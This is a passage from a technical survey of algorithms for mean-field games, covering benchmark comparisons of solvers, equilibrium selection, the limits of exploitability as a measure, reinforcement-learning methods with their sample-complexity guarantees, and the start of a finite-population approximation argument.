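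Magnino and colleagues skip the library and search over policies directly with a particle swarm. Each of 200 particles is a complete table $\theta_i$ of softmax scores, one for every state and action. In each round the particles move according to

$$v_i\leftarrow w\,v_i+c_1\rho_1(b_i-\theta_i)+c_2\rho_2(b-\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+v_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the least exploitable table that particle $i$ has found, $b$ is the least exploitable that any particle has found, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are random numbers, and $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights. The method needs no assumption about the game, only a way to compute exploitability.

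### Eight solvers on the same games

Researchers have mostly tested their solvers on examples of their own, so results were hard to compare. Bench-MFG, the benchmark by Magnino and colleagues, runs eight solvers on a common set of stationary games. It has a class for each feature that could help or hinder a solver:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| No interaction | Walking towards the better end of a line |
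| Contractive | Two spots, with a switching cost too high for crowding to matter |
| Monotone | Beach with one bar |
| Several equilibria | Beach with two bars |
| Potential | Spreading out over four connected rooms |
| Cyclic | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Population affects transitions | An epidemic, and a grid where crowded cells block entry |

Fictitious play converged even in non-monotone games, where convergence is not guaranteed. Mirror descent often reached low exploitability, especially in the cyclic game, but it was sensitive to its settings, which were tuned separately for each game in the benchmark. The particle swarm did better than fictitious play on several of these small games.

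Results on hand-made games may depend partly on which games were chosen, so Magnino and colleagues also generate random ones. They draw base rewards and transition probabilities at random, then draw how strongly the share of people in each state affects them. These effects are either added to the base values or multiplied by them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of exploitability over ten games of each type. In each label, the first symbol describes transitions and the second describes rewards, with "+" for additive effects and "×" for multiplicative ones.

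| Solver | 5 states, 5 actions (+, ×) | 5 states, 5 actions (×, ×) | 25 states, 10 actions (+, +) | 25 states, 10 actions (×, +) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated best response | 1.65 ± 3.30 | 0.07 ± 0.22 | 0.0010 ± 0.0017 | 0.0002 ± 0.0006 |
| Damped best response | 1.45 ± 2.85 | 0.04 ± 0.12 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.00003 ± 0.0001 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 ± 1.65 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.0026 ± 0.0036 | 0.0003 ± 0.0007 |
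| Policy iteration | 1.87 ± 3.59 | 0.04 ± 0.12 | 0.0030 ± 0.0046 | 0.0027 ± 0.0080 |
| Smooth policy iteration | 2.32 ± 4.87 | 0.32 ± 0.97 | 0.0010 ± 0.0026 | 0.0003 ± 0.0009 |
| Boltzmann policy iteration | 1.06 ± 1.86 | 0.74 ± 0.85 | 0.95 ± 0.29 | 0.93 ± 0.32 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 ± 3.08 | 1.01 ± 0.43 | 1.44 ± 0.39 | 1.47 ± 0.45 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 3.86 ± 1.90 | 4.02 ± 2.16 |

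In the second column, four solvers have a standard deviation three times their mean, which is what one failure and nine almost exact solutions would produce across the ten games. Mirror descent has a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 0.43 in the same column, so it fell short on most of the games. It is generally among the weakest methods on random games, and its sensitivity to the step size may be part of the reason.

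Plain repeated best response does surprisingly well on the larger games, probably because the random influences of different states, if independent, partly cancel when the population spreads out. The combined effect of an evenly spread population is about 45% of a single state's influence with 5 states, 20% with 25 and 5% with 400. When this effect is small, the best response seldom changes with the forecast. Many economic and epidemic models have no such cancellation, because everyone reacts to the same average. Magnino and colleagues advise always running repeated best response first, since a game that it solves in a few rounds doesn't need a more elaborate method.

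The particle swarm performs worse as the policy table grows. It searches over 25 scores in the five-state games, 250 in the 25-state games and 2,400 in the largest test, which has 400 states and six actions. In that test, with multiplicative transitions and additive rewards, its exploitability was about 5.3, while every other solver except Boltzmann policy iteration and mirror descent stayed below 0.001. It also took 432 seconds, compared with 274 for fictitious play and under 181 for the rest. Adding particles helps only a little. In the four-room game, going from 50 to 800 particles on an ordinary processor cut exploitability from 0.99 to 0.64 and raised the running time from 6 to 67 seconds. On the beach with two bars, 50 particles reached an exploitability of about 0.00001.

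These solvers are all given the rules of the game. Magnino and colleagues tested two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, that have to estimate the best response instead, using them inside fictitious play on the one-bar beach. PPO adjusts a policy directly in small steps, and DQN trains a neural network to predict action values. Both ended with an exploitability similar to that of exact best responses, although they differed along the way and in how much their results varied between runs. The game has only 21 combinations of spot and action, and Magnino and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

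### When a game has several equilibria

In games with strategic complements, the starting point has a predictable effect on which equilibrium a solver finds. Suppose a high-quality firm in the toy market earns $m$, the share of high-quality firms, instead of $1/(1+m)$, as it might if customers visit a market only when most of its products are good. A low-quality firm then invests if $m$ is above 0.633, and the game has three equilibria: no firm invests and $m=0$, every low-quality firm invests and $m=0.833$, or 35% of low-quality firms invest and $m=0.633$.

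Lee and colleagues study an algorithm that finds equilibria in such games. In each round it computes the best response to the current distribution, then moves the population forward by only one date instead of to its long-run distribution. Suppose the algorithm starts with everyone in the lowest state.

1. The next distribution cannot be lower than the first, because nothing is.
2. With complements, agents who face a higher distribution act at least as strongly, and the population moves to a distribution at least as high. The third distribution is therefore no lower than the second, and so on.
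3. The sequence can only rise, so it converges. It can never pass an equilibrium, because the same argument keeps it below every one of them. Its limit is the lowest equilibrium.

Similarly, if everyone starts in the highest state, the sequence falls to the highest equilibrium. In the modified market, the sequence from the top is 1, 0.9, 0.86, 0.844, down to 0.833, while the sequence from the bottom stays at 0. Lee and colleagues state their convergence theorem for any starting distribution, but the ordering argument alone guarantees only that a sequence starting between these two stays between them. This proves convergence if the highest and lowest equilibria coincide.

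Their agents also make mistakes. A trembling-hand policy takes its preferred action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the others with equal small probabilities, and the agent takes its own future mistakes into account when it chooses. This refinement can eliminate equilibria that depend on nobody making mistakes, but it does not eliminate the bad equilibrium here. If 10% of low-quality firms invest by mistake, $m$ rises to only 0.33, and the others still prefer not to invest. They would prefer to invest only if mistakes were more frequent than 35%.

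Damped best response can't reach the middle equilibrium. If the forecast is slightly above 0.633, all low-quality firms invest and the forecast rises further. If the forecast is slightly below 0.633, it falls to zero. Guo and Laurière show for a similar game, in which people prefer the more popular of two actions, that no amount of damping prevents this.

Light's halving search selects an equilibrium by a different rule. In the modified market it starts at 0.5, where nobody would invest, keeps the lower half at each step and ends at zero. In the epidemic model of Magnino and colleagues, with the values used earlier, it instead ends at an equilibrium with infection. It starts at an infected share of 0.5 and then tries 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. At 0.0625 everyone goes out and infection would rise to 24%, so the search moves back up and converges to about 10.6%. Repeated best response from a forecast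 of no infection would stay at the disease-free equilibrium.

On the beach with two bars, mirror descent and the particle swarm started from comparable random policies and reached different equilibria. Guo and Laurière measured how the starting point affects MF-OMO in a game where animals are safest in a herd. The game has five places, and gathering at any of the first three is equally good. They started MF-OMO at random points near one of these three equilibria, 20 times for each. It reached that equilibrium in 65% to 75% of runs from the closest starts and in 25% to 45% from the most distant ones. MF-OMO is guaranteed to converge from a start near enough to an equilibrium, but the region that is near enough can be very small.

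### What low exploitability does not reveal

All three equilibria of the modified market have an exploitability of zero. The average firm's lifetime value is 0 in the worst, 2.11 in the middle and 4.44 in the best. Without random movement, the gathering at the far end of the two-bar beach also has an exploitability of zero, although people there earn half of what they would at a bar.

In the grid game in Bench-MFG, people lose 1 per date until they reach a target cell, and nobody can enter a cell that holds 18% or more of the population. Magnino and colleagues found an equilibrium in which everyone stands still. Under the game's rules, standing still is an equilibrium whenever at least 18% of people are at the target, because the others cannot get in. Anywhere from none to 82% of the population can be stuck outside, losing 1 per date, under the same policy. Reporting a solver's policy and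 exploitability without the distribution would hide this difference.

Low exploitability doesn't guarantee that behaviour is close to equilibrium. When several actions are almost equally good, large errors in the policy barely reduce an individual's return. In the original toy market, Boltzmann policy iteration at a temperature of 0.5 has an exploitability of 0.15, or 8% of the average firm's equilibrium value of 1.93. Yet its low-quality firms invest 1.7 times as often as they would at the equilibrium, so the solution predicts investment badly.

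The measure averages over agents who start from the population's own distribution, so it is also unaffected by what a policy prescribes in states that the distribution never reaches. That matters as soon as a shock pushes people into those states. A low value does not imply stability either, as the middle equilibrium of the modified market shows.

Exploitability is measured in units of reward, so 0.01 is tiny on the two-bar beach, where people earn 60 per date, but larger relative to the rewards in rock-paper-scissors, where nobody can earn more than 1. In some of their experiments, Guo and Laurière divide exploitability by its value at the start of the run, which removes the units but makes the result depend on how exploitable the first policy was.

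### Letting a mediator choose

If a game has several equilibria, agents need some way to agree on one. A mediator can provide it by drawing an outcome at random and privately recommending a policy to each agent. Muller and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium with such a lottery $\rho$, which first draws a mixture of policies $\nu$ for the whole population and then a policy $\pi$ from $\nu$ for each agent. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and use some fixed policy $\pi'$:

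$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\rho,\ \pi\sim\nu}\big[J(\pi';\mu(\nu))-J(\pi;\mu(\nu))\big]\le0\quad\text{for every }\pi',$$

where $\mu(\nu)$ is the distribution that the mixture induces. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because agents must also have no reason to deviate after hearing their own recommendation. On the two-bar beach, a mediator who flips a coin and sends everyone to the left or the right bar satisfies both definitions. Both bars get customers over time, and people never gather at a worse spot.

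Rock-paper-scissors, played once, shows the difference between a correlated equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose the mediator picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability and recommends it to everyone. Players who follow the recommendation always tie. A player who commits to one move in advance wins, loses and ties equally often, so deviating gains nothing on average and the lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" knows that everyone else has heard it too and would switch to paper, so the lottery is not a correlated equilibrium. Repeated best response cycles endlessly through the three moves in this game, and picking a random step of that cycle gives the same lottery.

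Muller and colleagues use algorithms that keep regret low, where regret is how much more an agent would have earned by using the best single policy in every round. Total regret over $T$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt T$. Picking one of the rounds at random therefore gives a coarse correlated equilibrium, up to an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The argument does not assume crowd aversion or that play converges from round to round.

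A game can have so many coarse correlated equilibria that one must again choose among them. Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026), in *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, note that infinitely many can exist alongside a single ordinary equilibrium, and that some games have them but no ordinary equilibrium. They let the mediator pick the best one by its own criterion, such as total emissions, which may differ from what the agents want.

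Choosing the lottery is a linear program, because both the mediator's criterion and the agents' conditions for following the recommendation are linear in the lottery's probabilities. In each round, the algorithm shifts the lottery towards what the mediator prefers, with a penalty proportional to the agents' regret, and increases the penalty's weight when agents would gain by ignoring the recommendation. The error of the averaged lottery shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ rounds, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. The proof assumes that there is always a single best deviation.

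In Campi and colleagues' experiments with flocking and with firms that cut emissions, the mediator's criterion determines how far the outcome moves from uncoordinated behaviour towards cooperation. However, the agents must decide whether to follow the mediator before the lottery takes place, and must then keep to that decision. A mediator who can't enforce this commitment needs the stricter correlated equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors rules out assigning everyone the same choice.

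## How can agents learn the equilibrium without a model of the game?

The solvers described so far are given the rules of the game, meaning the reward for every state, action and distribution, and the probability of every move. An advertiser bidding in an online auction doesn't know these rules and must learn from the results of its bids. Laurière and colleagues note that game theorists use "learning" for a process in which players adjust to one another until they reach an equilibrium, while machine-learning researchers use it for a program that improves with data. Fictitious play with known rules is learning only in the first sense. Reinforcement learning for mean-field games tries to combine the two.

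### What the learner can observe

Most methods assume a simulator that returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state for any state, action and population distribution the learner chooses. This requires less than knowing the rules of the game, but it is still a strong assumption. For example, a firm cannot test what it would earn if 90% of its rivals had excellent products.

Other methods follow a single agent from state to state and record its actions and rewards. The learner cannot jump to an arbitrary state to collect more data there. It must also estimate the population distribution from the same data, usually by assuming that the share of time a typical agent spends in each state is close to the share of the population in that state at one moment.

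### A fast population and a slow policy

Subramanian and Mahajan use a simulator. Their method keeps a current distribution $\mu_k$ and a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta_k$, which could be the weights of a neural network or just the threshold of a threshold policy. Each step updates both:

$$\mu_{k+1}=\mu_k+\eta^\mu_k\big[\widehat\Phi(\mu_k,\pi_{\theta_k})-\mu_k\big],\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta^\theta_k\,G_k .$$

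The program computes $\widehat\Phi$ by drawing a batch of agents from $\mu_k$, letting each take one action under the current policy, and recording the share that ends up in each state. $G_k$ is an estimate of $\partial J/\partial\theta$, which measures how an agent's lifetime reward changes when its own policy changes and the distribution stays at $\mu_k$.

The step sizes $\eta^\mu_k$ and $\eta^\theta_k$ must each have an infinite sum, so that the updates can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. The ratio $\eta^\theta_k/\eta^\mu_k$ must also go to zero, so that the distribution has time to settle at the one the current policy induces before the policy changes much. For example, $\eta^\mu_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\eta^\theta_k=k^{-0.9}$ meet all these conditions, and after 1,000 steps the policy's step size is about an eighth of the distribution's.

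The program can estimate the gradient in two ways. If the policy gives each action a probability that varies smoothly with $\theta$, the program can use the likelihood-ratio method, which makes actions more probable when good results followed them. A threshold policy jumps from one action to the other, so the program instead tries two policies, one with $\theta$ slightly higher and one slightly lower, and compares their rewards.

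The second method can also find the planner's optimum. To find the equilibrium, the program evaluates both trial policies against the same distribution. To find the planner's optimum, it first simulates the population under each trial policy, then evaluates each policy against its own distribution. In the malware model, the two trial thresholds around 0.485 are equally good for a selfish agent, to a first approximation, but the lower one is better for the planner because it also reduces everyone else's infection. The likelihood-ratio method doesn't work for the planner because it requires knowing how the long-run distribution changes with $\theta$.

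### What a zero gradient guarantees

Subramanian and Mahajan prove convergence to what they call a local stationary mean-field equilibrium, where the policy induces the population distribution and the gradient $\partial J/\partial\theta$ is zero. They assume that rewards and transitions respond smoothly, that the estimates are correct on average with limited noise, and that under any fixed policy the population settles at a single distribution from every starting point.

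A zero gradient means only that very small changes to the policy neither help nor hurt, so a large change might still help a great deal. The two notions of equilibrium agree if the ordinary equilibrium is unique and the lifetime reward is a concave function of $\theta$ for every distribution, which Subramanian and Mahajan say holds for the malware model. Concavity is not a realistic assumption for neural networks. Swapping two hidden neurons in an optimal network changes the weights but not the policy, so the new weights are also optimal. If the reward were concave, the average of the two sets of weights would be optimal too, but it generally gives a worse policy.

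The theorem also seems to need another condition. It requires the fast update to settle for each fixed policy but says nothing about whether the slow one does. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each agent has a softmax policy over the three moves. Near the equilibrium, the slow update then behaves like

$$\dot\theta_R=\tfrac19(\theta_S-\theta_P),\quad \dot\theta_P=\tfrac19(\theta_R-\theta_S),\quad \dot\theta_S=\tfrac19(\theta_P-\theta_R),$$

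where the subscripts stand for rock, paper and scissors. The sum of the squares of the three parameters never changes, so the policy circles the equilibrium without approaching it. (This is a calculation, as are the other numbers below for the toy games and the exact solutions of the test games.)

In practice, Subramanian and Mahajan simulate the population for 200 time steps after each change of policy and then take one gradient step. They avoid methods with two shrinking step sizes because these converge slowly and are hard to tune.

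### The malware test

The first experiment uses the malware model with 1,000 agents, a repair cost of 0.5 and infection rounded to 101 levels. One version learns a threshold, starting from a random value, and the other trains a neural network with two hidden layers of five neurons. The experiment runs each version 100 times, with 200 policy updates per run, and compares the results with the exact equilibrium and the planner's optimum.

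The threshold version converged fairly quickly and varied little between runs, and the learned equilibrium differed from the learned planner's optimum, as it should. Learning the threshold, a single number, took 80 million transitions per run, because each gradient estimate compared two thresholds over 1,000 simulated histories of 200 dates.

The published comparison tracks lifetime reward, which is a poor measure of distance from an equilibrium. Everyone gets a better average reward with a common threshold slightly below the equilibrium's 0.485, so a run that stopped there would look better than the equilibrium. But individual agents could gain by deviating from that threshold. Exploitability would have shown this and is easy to calculate in the malware model.

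### Two clusters of firms

The second experiment has no exact solution to compare with. Subramanian and Mahajan simulated 100 firms with three products each and trained a neural network with layers of 8 and 16 neurons to decide which products to invest in. They grouped 100 runs by their performance over the last ten updates, and one group contained 52% of the runs and another 42%. They concluded that the game has several local equilibria.

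The two groups cannot both be equilibria in the ordinary sense. As explained earlier, average quality never falls below 0.4 under the transition rule that Subramanian and Mahajan describe in words, so rivals do not affect a firm's decision. Their printed formula gives a different rule, under which a firm's quality can fall temporarily. But only firms below a cut-off invest, and they continue until they are above it, so the long-run average also stays above 0.4. Under either rule, each firm's problem has one best policy, apart from ties, so all equilibrium runs should have the same performance, up to sampling noise.

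So at least one cluster, and possibly both, consists of runs that stopped somewhere else. A neural network can get stuck when it assigns an action a probability $p$ close to 0 or 1, because the gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$ and almost vanishes. If the network learned never to invest, quality would stay at 0.5 on average, and the three products together would give a lifetime reward of 1.5 per firm. At the true equilibrium under the described rule, the reward is only about 0.6, because all firms invest and their better products lower one another's rewards. A plot of performance would therefore make the stuck policy look better, although any single firm could gain about 1.0 by starting to invest. Exploitability would show whether either cluster is of this kind, but Subramanian and Mahajan do not report it.

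### Why Q-learning needed a softmax

In the same year, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mean-Field Games*, took a different approach, based on Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the action values $Q(x,a)$ without knowing the transition probabilities. After each observed move from $x$ to $x'$, it adjusts one entry of the table:

$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow Q(x,a)+\eta\,\big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(x',b)-Q(x,a)\big].$$

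Guo and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an advertiser who repeatedly bids for space on web pages. The state is the advertiser's remaining budget. The winner pays the second-highest bid, plus a penalty if that price exceeds its budget, and gains the value of the clicks, which it learns only afterwards. The chance of winning depends on how everyone else bids, so the reward depends on the population's actions as well as its states.

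The obvious algorithm holds the population fixed, runs Q-learning until the table is accurate, has every agent take the best action in the table, and simulates the new population. Guo and colleagues found that this is unstable. In the toy market with two quality levels, low-quality firms are indifferent between investing and not investing even when the forecast is exactly right, so a small estimation error in the table determines whether all of them invest or none do. More data makes the error smaller but does not help, because only the sign of the error matters.

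Guo and colleagues replaced the best action with a softmax over the estimated values. In the toy market with an entropy bonus and a temperature of 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the estimated benefit of investing changes the next share of high-quality firms by only about 0.03. Guo and colleagues analysed the method's convergence and computational cost, and reported that it was more stable and accurate in the auction game than existing multi-agent learning algorithms. Two years later, Cui and Koeppl proved that exact best responses almost never give a contraction in finite games, which explained why some smoothing was necessary. As described earlier, a high temperature makes the algorithm stable but biases the equilibrium.

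### One algorithm for the equilibrium and the planner's optimum

The methods above solve the agent's problem almost completely before they update the population, or the other way round. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, update both at every step:

$$\mu_{k+1}=\mu_k+\eta^\mu_k\big[\mu_kP_k-\mu_k\big],\qquad Q_{k+1}=Q_k+\eta^Q_k\big[r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\max_bQ_k(x',b)-Q_k\big],$$

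where $P_k$ contains the transition probabilities when everyone takes the best action according to $Q_k$. They propose that the relative size of the two steps determines which problem the algorithm solves. If the distribution changes much more slowly than $Q$, the agent has time to find its best response to a nearly frozen population, and the algorithm approaches the equilibrium. If the distribution changes much faster, it follows every change in behaviour almost at once, as it does for a planner, and the algorithm approaches the planner's optimum.

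The sampled version of the algorithm follows one agent through successive episodes. It estimates the distribution at each date from the states the agent reached at that date in earlier episodes, giving recent episodes more weight. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value 85% of the time and a random one otherwise.

Angiuli and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game with a known solution. An agent controls its velocity $a$ along a line, and random shocks also move it. Written as a reward, its objective is

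$$r(x,a,\mu)=-\tfrac12a^2-0.25\,(x-1.5z)^2-0.5\,(x-0.6)^2-5z^2,$$

where $z$ is the population's average position. The last term does not affect selfish agents, since nobody can move $z$ alone. At the equilibrium, they gather around the point where the remaining position terms balance, which is $z=0.8$. A planner does count the last term and keeps the average close to zero, at 0.05. Leaving aside the random spread around the average, the equilibrium costs each agent 3.26 per unit of time, while the planner's solution costs 0.16.

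The algorithm ran for 80,000 episodes. The distribution's step size in episode $k$ was $(1+k)^{-\omega_\mu}$, and the step size for $Q$ at a state and action visited $n$ times was $(1+n)^{-\omega_Q}$. The step sizes in the table are calculated for a state and action visited once per episode.

| | Run for the equilibrium | Run for the planner's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents ($\omega_Q$, $\omega_\mu$) | 0.55, 0.85 | 0.65, 0.15 |
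| Final step size for $Q$ | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| Final step size for the distribution | 0.00007 | 0.18 |
| Exact average position | 0.80 | 0.05 |

With the first setting, the algorithm learned policies and a distribution close to the equilibrium, and the error in the average position kept shrinking. With the second setting, it came close to the planner's solution, but the error oscillated. An exponent of 0.15 violates the condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so the noise in the distribution never averages out. At a step size of 0.18, the estimate is about as accurate as an average of ten observations. Angiuli and colleagues averaged the results of the last 10,000 episodes to reduce the noise.

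Subramanian and Mahajan's distribution also moves faster than the policy, but their method looks for an equilibrium rather than the planner's solution because it holds the distribution fixed while estimating the gradient. The gradient therefore leaves out the effect of behaviour on the distribution, however quickly the distribution catches up afterwards. In the toy infection game, when half of infected agents protect themselves, Subramanian and Mahajan's gradient is zero, while the planner's, which includes this effect, is $+\tfrac12$.

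The two formulas above do not include the effect either. When both updates have stopped, $Q$ contains the correct values against $\mu$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that the best actions in $Q$ induce, so the result is an equilibrium whatever the step sizes were. For the planner's case, Angiuli and colleagues therefore update $Q(x,a)$ using the distribution that would result if everyone took action $a$ in state $x$. They argue that the sampled algorithm does this too. A plausible reason is that the agent's own latest position makes up 18% or more of the estimated distribution, so its reward falls when it moves the average in a harmful direction. How well this imitates a planner in other games is uncertain, because the convergence argument assumes that both updates settle and the experiments cover only one benchmark.

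The argument for the equilibrium is stronger, but the algorithm returns one best action per state, so it cannot represent an equilibrium in which agents must randomise. Damped best response without policy averaging has the same limit.

Angiuli and colleagues stress that their method needs no simulator of the population, which makes it easier to apply to real problems. But it does need an environment that calculates rewards from the estimated distribution. In a real market, rewards depend on what other firms actually do, even while the learner's estimate is still wrong. The method also needed a lot of experience, with one run taking 160 million steps, at 2,000 steps per episode, for a problem with 41 positions and 21 actions.

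### Guarantees for a single path

uz Zaman (2022), in *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path*, gives a guarantee for learning from one agent's experience. As in the equilibrium version of unified Q-learning, the policy changes quickly and the distribution slowly. The main assumption is that the agent's decision problem is communicating, which means that for any two states there is some policy that can take the agent from one to the other. The toy market meets this assumption, since a low-quality firm can invest and a high-quality product eventually depreciates.

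Under this assumption, the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Uz Zaman notes that this rate is similar to the rates of methods that use a simulator for the distribution. The experiments include problems that are not communicating, where the theorem does not apply. The paper calls the method sandbox learning because an agent could use the result as a starting point before it enters a game with real opponents.

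According to *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026), Zeng and colleagues have since proved finite-time guarantees for a single-path method that needs no smoothing and allows several equilibria, provided the game has a certain structure. Their method maximises the average reward per date and learns a policy and an estimate of its value at the same time. Ocello and colleagues proved bounds for a method that needs more than a single path but less than a full simulator. The learner can reset the agent and then let it move forward, but cannot query every state and action.

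### How much data is enough?

*Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder than Single-Agent RL* (2024) shows that learning a mean-field game need not take more data than learning a single-agent problem. The learner starts with a list of candidate models that contains the true one. In each round it runs a policy computed from the remaining candidates, compares the observed behaviour with each candidate's predictions, and eliminates those that fit badly. With high probability, the search ends after at most $\log_2|\mathcal M|+1$ rounds for $|\mathcal M|$ candidates, so a million candidates take at most about 20 rounds.

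The comparison with single-agent learning is about data, not computing time. The learner must check every remaining candidate in each round and solve games along the way. Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the rules are known. Akbaş and colleagues cite a proof by Yardim and colleagues that computing approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete without assumptions such as contraction or monotonicity. Researchers know of no efficient general method for PPAD-complete problems, which include finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game.

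Akbaş and colleagues prove a more practical result for agents who maximise their long-run average reward per date plus an entropy bonus. Their algorithm uses a simulator and repeats three steps.

1. Freeze the distribution and run Q-learning with a softmax in place of the maximum. Each of $n$ iterations queries every state and action once.
2. Draw $N$ further samples for every state and action to estimate the transition probabilities.
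3. Move the population forward by one date, using the learned policy and the estimated probabilities.

With an average reward there is no discount factor to shrink errors, so the proof needs another source of stability. Akbaş and colleagues assume that some part of the next state's distribution is always the same. At every date, whatever the agent's state, its action and the population, it moves with probability at least $\varepsilon$ according to one fixed distribution. $K$ bounds how strongly the agent's state, its action and the population affect the transition probabilities, and $L$ does the same for rewards. The algorithm's underlying map is a contraction if

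$$K<\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau>\frac{KL(\varepsilon+K)}{\varepsilon^2(\varepsilon-K)},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The equilibrium distribution is then unique. With a fixed amount of data per round, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt N$. If the amount of data grows geometrically from round to round, the floor disappears. The total number of samples for an error of $\epsilon$ then grows like $\epsilon^{-2}$, compared with $\epsilon^{-4}$ for the single-path method, but under much stronger assumptions.

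The experiment is a small routing game in which users have a good or bad connection and choose between a stable route that costs 0.5 and a cheaper one that costs 0.2. Connections get worse as more users have bad ones. With $K=0.2$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.68$, the temperature must exceed 0.79, and Akbaş and colleagues set it to 2. In the smoothed equilibrium, 23.8% of users have a bad connection. Starting from an even split, the learned distribution ended with a total absolute error across the two shares of about 0.04 with 100 samples, 0.012 with 1,000 and 0.0037 with 10,000, which matches the predicted rate.

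The constants in the theorem are far more pessimistic than the experiment. To guarantee an error of 0.01, the bound requires about 700 million Q-learning iterations in each round, even with perfect estimates of the transition probabilities. The experiment also started with much larger Q-learning step sizes than the theorem allows. So the theorem shows how the error falls as data grows, but it doesn't help decide how much data to collect.

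The routing game is also an easy test because the cheap route is better for each user however congested the network is. The stable route raises the chance of a good connection by 7 or 14 percentage points, and a good connection is worth 1.11 more than a bad one, but the stable route subtracts an extra 0.3 from the reward. With exact best responses, everyone would use the cheap route and 29.3% would have a bad connection. Repeated best response would find this equilibrium without smoothing. At a temperature of 2, about 47% of users choose the stable route, and a single user who always took the cheap one would raise its average reward from 0.32 to 0.42 per date.

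The condition $K<\varepsilon$ excludes many of the games discussed earlier, because it requires an agent's choice to influence its next state less than the part of the transition that is always the same. In the toy market, investing raises a low-quality firm's chance of high quality by 0.5, but $\varepsilon$ is only 0.1. In the malware model, repair always produces a clean machine and neglecting a badly infected one never does, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. No choice of temperature makes the condition hold in these games.

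### Policies for a changing population

The policies above are optimal only if the population follows the forecast, so an alternative is to learn a policy that also takes the current distribution as an input. The toy infection game with two dates shows the difference. Suppose a share $z_0$ of the population is infected at the first date. If an infected agent protects itself with probability $q$, the share infected at the second date is

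$$z_1=\tfrac12(1-z_0)+z_0(1-q),$$

and protection is worth its cost only if $z_1$ is at least 0.7. The equilibrium policy is therefore $q=\tfrac12-0.2/z_0$ if $z_0$ is above 0.4, and $q=0$ otherwise. If everyone starts infected, 30% should protect themselves. A learner trained only on that start would keep recommending 30%, but if half the population is infected, the right figure is 10%, and each person who protects themselves under the old policy loses 0.05.

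Guo and colleagues wrote policies as functions of both the agent's state and the distribution. But their algorithm keeps the forecast of the distribution fixed while the agent learns, so it again searches over policies that depend only on the agent's own state. To learn the full function, a program must train on many distributions, including some that would never occur in its own equilibrium.

The input also becomes very large. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* treats the planner's problem, where the whole distribution becomes the state of one large decision problem. One of its methods applies Q-learning to a grid of possible distributions. If shares change in steps of 5%, a game with four states has 1,771 possible distributions, and one with ten states has about 10 million. Larger games need a neural network instead of a table. The book also notes that shocks that hit everyone at once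 keep the distribution random even with infinitely many agents, so agents cannot always use a fixed forecast.

Neural networks can also help when the forecast is reliable but the agent's own state is complicated. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Mean-Field Games with Regenerative Reformulation*, solve games over a limited time in which each agent's state consists of up to 10,000 numbers. Because simulating the whole crowd from start to finish after every change of policy would be very slow, they imagine that the game restarts whenever it ends, with each agent drawing a new starting state. The equilibrium distribution over both time and state is then the long-run distribution of this repeating process.

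The program represents the population by a large set of simulated agents, each at its own point in time. In each round it moves a random batch of them forward by one small time step and uses these moves to update the distribution and two networks, one that estimates values and one that chooses actions. A third network searches for states where the value estimates are inconsistent, so that training can correct them. Because the policy takes time as an input, it can adjust to the population's expected path, but not to departures from that path.

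Fang and colleagues simulate each step from known formulas for how agents drift and fluctuate, so their method does not learn an unknown game. Deep reinforcement learning without such formulas has been tested on much smaller problems. Magnino and colleagues, for example, compared PPO and DQN on a beach with seven spots and three actions.

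## How good is the infinite-population answer for a finite population?

The solvers and learning methods described so far find a policy for an infinite population, but real towns and markets have a limited number of agents. The standard theorem says that the policy still works if there are enough of them. Suppose $N$ agents all follow the mean-field equilibrium policy $\pi$, and let $J_N(\pi';\pi)$ be the expected lifetime reward of one agent who uses $\pi'$ while the other $N-1$ use $\pi$. Then

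$$\max_{\pi'}J_N(\pi';\pi)-J_N(\pi;\pi)\ \le\ \varepsilon_N,\qquad\text{typically with}\quad \varepsilon_N=\frac{C}{\sqrt N},$$

where $C$ depends on the game but not on $N$. Nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon_N$ by deviating, and game theorists call such a set of policies an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

### Why the theorem holds

Guo and Laurière prove a version of this result without a convergence rate for games that end at a fixed date, where rewards vary continuously with the population and transitions do not depend on it. The argument has four steps.

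1. When everyone follows $\pi$, the agents' states are independent draws from the equilibrium distribution $\mu_n$. By the law of large numbers, the share of agents actually in state $x$ is close to $\mu_n(x)$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mu_n(x)(1-\mu_n(x))/N}$.
2. If one agent deviates, the others carry on as before, because their policies depend only on the date and their own states. The deviator can change each share by at most $1/N$.
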